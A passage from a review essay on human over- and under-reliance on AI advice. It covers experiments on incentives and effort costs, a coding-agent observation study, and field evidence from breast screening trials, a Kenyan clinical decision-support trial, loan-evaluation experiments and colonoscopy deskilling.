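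The second experiment gave some of its 485 participants 30 seconds per puzzle. This time limit lowered accuracy without the chatbot from 47% to 33%. It lowered accuracy less for frequent chatbot users when the chatbot was right, but they had chosen to use it often and may have differed from the others in other ways. People with the time limit opened the chatbot about as often as people with unlimited time (50% against 54%) and followed its wrong answers about as often. However, an analysis of all three experiments together found more surrender under time pressure. Padmakumar and colleagues' assumption that a deadline increases reliance may therefore not hold for every task.

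In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for every right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42% of the time, compared with 20% in the control group. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious. This is one of the clearer signs that people can become more selective about advice. But Shaw and Nave tested incentives and feedback only together, so their separate effects are unknown. The money may have made people try harder, and the feedback showed them that the chatbot made mistakes.

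People with incentives and feedback also did much better on the one puzzle they had to solve alone, which complicates the comparison. Their accuracy was about 19 points lower with wrong advice than on that puzzle, compared with about 12 points lower in the control group. One puzzle per person is an imprecise baseline, so the difference between the two drops may be due to chance. Still, there is no sign that incentives and feedback reduced the damage from wrong advice. They seem to have made people better at the puzzles whether or not they received wrong advice.

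### When checking costs more than it returns

If money and feedback can change how people treat advice, over-reliance may be partly a choice about effort. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, apply a cost-benefit framework from behavioural economics. A person can accept the AI's answer, do the task alone, or check the answer, perhaps using an explanation. She weighs the benefit of engaging with the task against the effort it would take.

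This could explain why adding explanations often failed to reduce over-reliance in earlier studies. If checking an explanation takes as much work as doing the task, the explanation saves the user no effort. An explanation that makes a mistake easy to spot should help. That may be why full explanations protected people better than partial ones in De Jong and colleagues' experiments.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, give a formal version with only two options, accepting the AI's answer and solving the case alone. Let *A* be the AI's chance of being right on a case and *H* the person's chance if she solves it herself. A right answer gains her *g*, a wrong one costs her *l*, and solving the case takes effort worth *e*. Then:

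- Accepting is worth *Ag* − (1 − *A*)*l* on average.
- Solving is worth *Hg* − (1 − *H*)*l* − *e* on average.

She does at least as well by accepting whenever

*A* ≥ *H* − *e*/(*g* + *l*).

Suppose a doctor gains 1 unit for a right diagnosis, loses 1 for a wrong one, and loses 0.2 to the effort of checking. She will then accept the AI's answer even if it is up to 10 percentage points less likely to be right than her own. If the gain and loss from the diagnosis are ten times larger, the margin shrinks to 1 point. In this model, she can over-rely on the AI without bias or misplaced trust, even if she knows exactly how accurate it is.

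An employer could cancel this effect with a bonus for each case that people solve correctly by themselves. The average bonus per case must equal the effort, *e*, so the bonus for each correct case must be *e*/*H*. For a doctor who is right 80% of the time, that is 0.25 units.

### Paying people to decide for themselves

Holstein and colleagues tested such bonuses with 180 people, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs. Each photograph appeared with the AI's answer and a confidence level. People could accept the answer or click to solve the case themselves, which hid the AI's answer and opened a grid of 16 categories. The AI was right about half the time. There were three payment schemes, each with a maximum of £1.80:

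- The baseline group earned 6p for every right answer, whether or not it came from the AI.
- The fixed-bonus group earned 3p for a right answer, plus 3p if they had chosen to solve the case themselves.
- The targeted-bonus group earned 3p for a right answer, plus 6p for solving the case themselves, but only on the half of the photographs where the AI's confidence was below 50%.

| | Baseline | Fixed bonus | Targeted bonus |
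|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17% | 45% | 32% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses greatly reduced acceptance of the AI's answers, though probably by less than the table suggests. The researchers' averages give extra weight to people who accepted the answers almost always or almost never. Their separate results for three equal-sized sets of photographs imply acceptance rates closer to 21% with the fixed bonus and 33% with the targeted one.

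Much of the fall in acceptance didn't come from independent thought. People in the fixed-bonus group often chose to solve a case themselves and then entered the AI's answer. Some had probably reached the same answer on their own, but others wrote that they did it to collect the bonus. The group also reported almost the same mental load as the baseline group. An experimenter who looked only at acceptance would have concluded that the fixed bonus produced the most independent thinking.

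The targeted bonus did increase reported mental load. Holstein and colleagues also report that it improved accuracy by a statistically significant point, but this is doubtful. With 60 people in each group, an effect that small would normally give a *t* statistic of about 0.5, not the 5.0 they report. The targeted-bonus group also worked more slowly. Multiplying accuracy by the number of photographs gives about 15 correct answers per person, compared with about 16 in the baseline group and 17 in the fixed-bonus group. When speed matters as much as it did in this task, the extra thinking may not be worthwhile.

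### How a workflow changes the cost of thinking

Workflow design can still matter if, as the economic account holds, people skip checks that aren't worth the effort, because a workflow changes how much effort a check takes. An extra step therefore need not be something hospital staff just click through, even if the hospital doesn't change the rewards for checking. Several earlier results make sense in terms of these changes in effort.

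A doctor who must record a diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer can't avoid the work by accepting that answer, although she can still enter a hasty guess. A fixed 30-second wait gives her less reason to skip thinking, because skipping it doesn't shorten the wait. If the AI gives evidence but no recommendation, she has no answer to accept, which may be why this design led to learning in Gajos and Mamykina's experiments when answering first did not.

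The same reasoning may also explain why answering first can fail. Once the doctor has recorded a diagnosis, keeping it usually takes less effort than examining the image again when the AI disagrees. The veterinary radiologists who soon moved on after revealing the AI's estimates may have been saving effort. Saving effort would then lead people to over-rely on the AI when they see its advice first and to under-rely on it when they answer first.

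Holstein and colleagues did not test this extension. Because it can explain both accepting and rejecting advice, it is hard to prove wrong unless someone measures effort separately. Pride in their own diagnosis would also lead people to keep it. A useful experiment would make a second look at the image easier for some human-first readers than for others. If effort is the main obstacle, the readers given the easier second look should correct more of their mistakes.

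The account also implies that some skipped checks are sensible. When an AI is very accurate and checking is slow, a hospital may benefit more if its doctors spend that time on other work. The harder cases are those where the doctor has to make the effort but the patient is harmed by a mistake. Holstein and colleagues mention medical diagnosis, legal review and content moderation as fields where heavy caseloads make checking burdensome and pay may not reward it.

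### Long tasks with no single decision

Coding agents plan, write and run software with little supervision, which makes it harder to say where a person should stop and think. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) watched four engineers at a large software company in the Philippines use an agent called Cline to write a script. The script had to find a particular Excel file in a folder and copy data from it into a new workbook. The engineers' experience ranged from less than a year to more than ten years.

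The agent proposed a plan and, once the engineer approved it, wrote and ran the code. At the start, all four engineers worked to understand the request, and three read the plan and the conversation closely. While the agent worked, it filled the screen with text, and two engineers looked away. The paper's title quotes what one engineer said at this point. At the end, they mostly checked whether the new workbook looked right and paid little attention to the code. Afterwards, none could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first function did.

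Not knowing the number of functions is a weak sign of disengagement, because an engineer can check a script properly without counting them. But the pattern fits the economic account, since looking at a workbook takes seconds and reading unfamiliar code takes much longer. One engineer noticed inconsistencies in the output and gave the agent clearer instructions until the result was correct. A fault that left the workbook looking normal, such as code that fails when the folder is empty, would not have prompted that work.

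The study had four people, one task and no comparison group, so its finding is worth following up but can't be used to estimate how engineers behave. It does suggest that workflows that interrupt a single decision may do so at the wrong time. Questions about the agent's plan, like those that Ghosh and colleagues tried with writing tasks, would have reached these engineers when they were already paying attention. They were least attentive later, when there was code to check. Catalan and colleagues recommend forcing steps for coding agents, along with diagrams and speech to replace some of the text, but did not test these ideas.

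## Evidence from working systems: screening, clinics and lending

Hospitals and lenders use AI in daily work, where mistakes affect real patients and borrowers and staff see far more cases than they would in an experiment. Studies of this work rarely compare people who judge a case before seeing the AI's advice with people who judge it after. They usually compare people who have an AI with people who don't, so the effect of the order is mixed up with the effects of the AI's quality, the number of human readers and how the advice is displayed.

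### Where AI fits into double reading

The largest studies come from breast screening, which had a strict workflow before AI arrived. Two radiologists independently read each mammogram, a set of breast X-rays. In Germany, if either finds the scan suspicious, they discuss it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, which decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. European guidelines recommend double reading, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries have too few breast radiologists to sustain it easily.

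AI has entered this workflow in three main roles, the first of which is as a reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a study called ScreenTrustCAD. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's results, and a scan with a high enough AI score went to the conference even if neither radiologist had selected it. Because all three had read every scan, the researchers could also work out how the AI and one radiologist would have done as a pair. The pair would have found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls.

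This is the closest match in real screening to displacement, which Cabitza and colleagues had only simulated. The main difference is that radiologists settle the disputed scans together at the conference.

In the second role, the AI scores each scan before anyone reads it, and the score determines whether one or two radiologists read the scan. In the third, the AI gives no output until a radiologist has called a scan normal, and then raises an alert if it rates the scan as highly suspicious. This is a human-first workflow in which radiologists see AI advice only on the scans where it strongly conflicts with their reading.

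### An alert after the radiologist has decided

The German PRAIM study shows how such an alert works in routine use. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The radiologists could choose for each scan whether to use software with AI support. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two readers used it.

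The software gave its opinion before the radiologist judged some scans and after the radiologist judged others. It tagged the least suspicious scans "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it showed nothing at first. If the radiologist called one of these scans normal, an alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject the suggestion. The first judgement was not entirely independent, because radiologists could see that the scan had no "normal" tag. But this was only a weak hint, because about 40% of scans had no tag.

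In the AI group, 3,959 scans were suspicious enough to qualify for an alert. Radiologists using the software had already judged 1,726 of them suspicious, so the alert appeared only for the other 2,233. They accepted it for 1,077. The conferences recalled 541 of these women, of whom 204 had cancer. That is 38% of the women recalled after an accepted alert, compared with about 15% of all women recalled in the AI group.

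Radiologists changed their minds in 48% of cases in which they saw an alert. In the laboratory study of knee scans, radiologists who had answered first switched to the AI's answer in only 13% of disagreements. Several features of the alert could explain the difference. It appeared only when the AI's confidence was very high, and it showed where to look. Accepting it was also a small commitment, because the scan then went to a conference where colleagues shared the decision, whereas changing an answer in the knee study meant replacing one's own diagnosis with the AI's.

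The extra step added little time overall. Radiologists spent a median of 99 seconds on scans that triggered the alert and 30 seconds on scans for which the AI gave no assessment. Averaged over all scans in the AI group, the difference is about one second per scan.

Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be slightly too strong, because every scan had two readers and the other reader might have caught some. It is also unclear how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were false alarms and how many were missed chances to find cancer early. The researchers planned to check this with two to three years of follow-up.

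### What PRAIM can't separate

After statistical adjustment, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates did not differ significantly, at 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group. Cancers that followed accepted alerts amounted to 0.8 per 1,000 women, so the human-first step could account for most of the increase.

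The adjustment matters a great deal, since the unadjusted rates were only 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists used the AI software to read the scans it had tagged "normal", then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the usual software had better tools for examining suspicious scans. This left more cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis to correct for which radiologists read each scan and whether the AI had classed it as normal. They found little remaining bias when they checked. Still, an observational study with this much self-selection is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

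More than half of the extra cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue and may never do harm. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, was not statistically significant on its own.

PRAIM also provides rough evidence about the effect of showing AI advice first. The AI assessed the control group's scans too, but nobody saw the results, so researchers can compare scans with a visible "normal" tag to scans with a hidden one.

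| Scans the AI classed as normal | Tag visible (AI group) | Tag hidden (control group) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of scans | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Went to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Led to a recall | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 (1.3 per 10,000) | 25 (2.3 per 10,000) |

In these unadjusted counts, radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers among the scans where the tag was visible, compared with the roughly 36 they would have found at the control group's rate. This is what one would expect if radiologists looked less carefully at scans they had been told were normal. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that the tag may also reduce false alarms by making radiologists less likely to recall healthy women, but the counts don't show this.

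But the numbers are small. A radiologist who noticed something suspicious in a tagged scan may also have switched to the other software, which could have moved the cancer into the control group. Even if the tag caused radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the alerts led to many more diagnoses than that.

Eisemann and colleagues argue that showing the alert after the radiologist's judgement limits automation bias. This is plausible, but they had no comparison group of radiologists who saw the same marks from the start, so the results don't show that an alert works better after the judgement than before it.

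### Fewer readings and more cancers in Sweden

The Swedish trial MASAI randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to reading with AI, so it avoids the self-selection in PRAIM. The AI gave each scan a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The AI also gave the radiologists decision support as they read.

The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the first analysis covered 80,033 women and found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Recall rates were 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without, and the false positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The position paper *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* gives later figures of 6.4 and 5.0 cancers per 1,000, a 29% increase, with no significant rise in false positives. Radiologists did 44% fewer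 readings with AI, or about 112 per 100 women instead of 200.

The latest results concern interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings in women whose last scan seemed clear. Finding more harmless cancers does not reduce the number of interval cancers, so that number is a better test of benefit than the number of cancers found at screening. Interval cancers were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not worse, and it did.

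Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was significantly higher with AI, by 6.7 percentage points. This result is not fully independent of the earlier ones. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so it rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even if the number of interval cancers stays the same.

The sorting rule depends on the accuracy of the AI's scores, because a cancer with a score of 9 or less gets only one reader. In a retrospective study of Norwegian screening data, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, the software version that MASAI used gave the top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have read the 13% that the older version scored lower. Both versions gave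 the top score to about 45% of interval cancers, which the original readers had not caught.

The MASAI trial provides strong evidence for its AI workflow as a whole, but little evidence about whether radiologists should see the AI's advice before or after making their own judgement. The trial compared standard double reading with a workflow that combined a different number of readers, a sorting rule and decision support. Isolating the effect of order would require another group with the same sorting, in which radiologists saw the AI's marks only after recording a judgement.

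### When radiologists question the AI's results

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied what radiologists do when AI contradicts them, which counts of accepted and rejected alerts don't show. They observed radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital that used AI tools to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate children's bone age.

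The AI's results often differed from the radiologists' first judgements and came without reasons, which left the radiologists less certain than before. Only the radiologists in the department diagnosing lung cancer regularly used the results in their final judgements. They had developed ways of examining the AI's results, such as going back to the image and trying to work out what could have led to them. The radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and the results played little part in their decisions.

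Having an initial judgement was therefore not enough to make people engage with the AI's disagreement. This fits the study of dog X-rays, in which radiologists who answered first hardly ever changed their answers. The departments also differed in their tools and tasks, so the observations can't show why only one developed these habits. Time is one likely reason, since cases take longer when people question an opaque result.

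### A clinical tool that comments on each entry

In the screening studies, the AI assesses a finished image. A primary-care visit develops over several minutes, so a clinician may receive advice on the patient's history before she decides on a diagnosis.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of AI Consult at 16 clinics in Kenya run by the company Penda Health. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and provide much of Kenya's primary care, to work with or without the tool. AI Consult used GPT-4o to check the electronic record and showed green for no concerns, yellow for advice the clinician could ignore, or red for a warning.

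*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of a nearly identical version, describes when the advice appeared. The software sent the record to the model each time a clinician finished typing in an important field and moved to another. These fields covered the patient's main complaint, clinical notes, tests, diagnosis and medication. A red warning opened a window that the clinician had to acknowledge before continuing.

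The workflow was human-first for each entry, because the clinician wrote it before the AI commented, but the case as a whole was only partly human-first, because comments on earlier entries could affect later ones. For example, a clinician might describe a child's cough and fever, and the tool might warn that she hasn't recorded the breathing rate. If she then measures it, finds it high and diagnoses pneumonia, she has recorded her diagnosis before the AI comments on it, but the earlier warning has already influenced it.

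Penda settled on this timing after rejecting two others. In the first version, clinicians had to ask for feedback. They did so in only about 60% of visits, and often didn't act on correct advice. For the second version, Penda considered running the check only when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. A first judgement is harder to revise once someone else has heard it, so there is good reason to give advice soon after each entry rather than at the end.

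### Better notes, similar outcomes

The trial's main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned care at a higher level, or suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the AI, but the difference was not significant (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The adjustment reversed the direction of the result because the two groups' patients were spread differently across clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the control group. Agweyu and colleagues planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failure, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

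NIHR Birmingham BRC, a research centre that supports some of the researchers, announced the results in June 2026 under the title *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The claim is based on independent physicians' ratings of 2,000 sets of notes. Notes written with the AI had about 1.7 times the odds of a higher rating for diagnosis, treatment plan and completeness.

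Better notes don't necessarily mean better care, because the tool commented on the notes themselves and clinicians could copy its suggestions into them. The researchers also looked at specific prescribing decisions and found no clear improvement. Among patients with a fever, 42% in the AI group and 46% in the control group received the right antibiotic treatment, which meant no antibiotics for those who didn't need them.

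Clinicians' responses to red warnings suggest considerable under-reliance. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the warnings and judged 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the clinician's response unjustified in 72% of cases. Requiring clinicians to acknowledge a warning evidently didn't ensure that they acted on it. An earlier study of the tool, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), found that it helped clinicians fully remove a risk from their original notes in 8% of visits, or 12% of the visits in which they changed the notes.

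The human-first order may have contributed to this, since the clinicians had already committed themselves in writing, but so may time pressure, since the median visit lasted 11 minutes. No group saw the AI's advice before writing anything, so the study did not test the effect of order.

This order also means that the model reads the clinician's conclusions and may copy them, as GPT-4o often did in the tests by Lopez and colleagues. AI Consult instructs the model to look for errors, which may make it more critical. If it still accepts a confident but wrong diagnosis, the clinician will see a green tick. The experts' review couldn't detect these cases, because it covered only visits in which the model had flagged a problem.

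### What made loan evaluators think again

Two field experiments in lending are more relevant to slow thinking. The researchers varied what the evaluators could see, but did not test whether people should judge before seeing AI advice.

In *1 + 1 > 2?* (2025), Tian Lu and Yingjie Zhang worked with a company that makes small loans in China. Some evaluators saw 12 common facts about each applicant, such as income and payment history. Others saw about 60 more, including online shopping, phone use and time spent in places such as cinemas and hospitals. The researchers also varied whether evaluators worked with an AI and whether it explained its recommendations. Based on dual-process theory, they expected difficult cases and good explanations to each encourage analytic thinking.

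W. P. Carey School of Business' *Better together* gives the share of loans that borrowers failed to repay.

| Who decided, and with what | Default rate |
|---|---|
| Evaluators, before the company introduced AI | 12.8% |
| Evaluators alone, large set of facts | 10.6% |
| AI alone, large set of facts | 5.2% |
| Evaluators with the AI and its explanations, large set of facts | 3.1% |

Evaluators improved on the AI only when they had both many facts and an explanation. Lu and Zhang attribute the gain to active rethinking. When an explanation drew attention to an unfamiliar fact, evaluators connected it with other, overlooked facts that could correct the AI's mistake. The AI had treated online gaming as a sign of creditworthiness, which favoured men, and the evaluators' rethinking reduced this gender gap.

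The result fits the cost-benefit account of over-reliance. An evaluator can judge an application with 12 facts without much help from an explanation, but when there are more than 70, the explanation shows her where to look and saves more effort than it takes to read. The result did not depend on making her wait or commit to an answer.

But default rates alone can mislead, because they cover only the loans that a company makes. Evaluators could lower them by turning down more people, including many who would have repaid. The second experiment looked at wrongful rejections as well as defaults. It also varied the amount of information and the explanation. Wang, Zhang and Lu (2025) report in *The Power of Disagreement* that people and the algorithm together did better than either alone. Lu told ASU News (*Keeping tabs on the algorithm*, 2026) that the collaboration reduced wrongful rejections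 without significantly increasing approvals of people who later defaulted.

The evaluators usually did best by following the algorithm. The gains came from the few cases where they corrected it, and disagreeing too often made decisions worse. Showing them the algorithm's reasons did not greatly increase how often they disagreed, but it helped them judge when to disagree.

Noticing contradictions in the algorithm's advice helped the evaluators most. In a hypothetical case, the algorithm might recommend rejecting an applicant even though most of the factors it highlights suggest that she will repay. Evaluators also disagreed with the algorithm because their way of deciding differed from its own, but this did not lead to better decisions.

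In these loan decisions, a person's disagreement with the algorithm was a poor sign that it was wrong, and inconsistency in the algorithm's reasoning was a better one. This is a problem for human-first workflows, which rely on people noticing that the AI disagrees with them. Asking people to check whether the AI's reasons support its recommendation might therefore help more than asking them for their own answer first, but the experiment did not compare the two. Checking the reasons also works only if the explanation reflects how the system reached its recommendation.

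### Skill when the AI is switched off

Cabitza and Natali argue for friction partly to protect skill, and the best-known evidence that skill is at risk comes from colonoscopy. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had introduced an AI to highlight possible growths on the screen during the examination. The doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the AI arrived with 648 from the three months after.

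The share of unaided examinations in which experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4% within months. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the AI to direct their attention. But the study was observational, so a change in patients or workload between the two periods could have contributed.

The highlighting is AI-first because it appears while the doctor is still looking. Requiring a first judgement might have preserved the doctors' skill, but the study had no group that did this. It would also be hard to require in a live examination, because the doctor moves the camera continuously and can't stop to record an opinion about every stretch of bowel. A short delay before the highlighting appears would be easier to test.

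In the earlier Kenyan study, by contrast, Korom and colleagues found that the share of visits in which the AI's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool. They suggest that the clinicians were learning from it. People may well learn more from feedback on something they have just written than from a mark that shows them where to look. However, the clinicians may only have learned to write notes that the tool would not flag. The tool stayed on throughout, and only a test with it switched off would show whether they had become better clinicians.

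### Giving people and AI separate jobs

Rajpurkar and Topol (2025) propose a different solution in *Beyond Assistance*. They argue that AI assistance has often disappointed in radiology because doctors are not good at combining the AI's judgement with their own. Instead of refining the order in which both judge the same case, they would divide the work in one of three ways:

- The AI begins by gathering relevant background from the patient's record, and the radiologist then interprets the images.
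- The radiologist interprets the images, and the AI then helps to write the report and plan the follow-up.
- The AI and the radiologists take different cases, with the AI handling the clearer ones.

Rajpurkar and Topol call the first two "AI-first" and "doctor-first", but these names describe who does which task, not who gives the first opinion on the diagnosis. Neither fully removes influence. An AI that selects background information for a radiologist can steer her by what it leaves out.

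Dividing the cases has the most evidence behind it. Eisemann and colleagues used the PRAIM data to calculate what would have happened if nobody had read the scans that the AI tagged "normal". Radiologists would have had 57% less to read. Screening would still have found 16.7% more cancers than in the control group, compared with 17.6% in the actual study, and recalls would have been 15% lower. It would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found in tagged scans. This was a calculation, not a trial, and it assumes that radiologists would read the remaining scans as they did before, even though a larger share would contain cancer.

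The same study also contains the best argument against complete separation, which prevents good reactions to AI advice as well as bad ones. The alerts that led to 204 diagnoses worked because the AI and a radiologist had both judged the same scan. In the lending experiments, too, people and the AI together made better decisions than the AI alone.

A screening programme could combine arrangements by letting the AI clear the least suspicious scans, having radiologists read the others without advice, and showing an alert when a radiologist dismisses a scan that the AI rates highly suspicious. In PRAIM, the alert appeared on fewer than one scan in a hundred. The weakness is that nobody would read the cleared scans, so a fault in the AI might go unnoticed until the missed cancers caused symptoms. Mixing an unlabelled random sample of the cleared scans into radiologists' other work would help to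 catch such a fault earlier.
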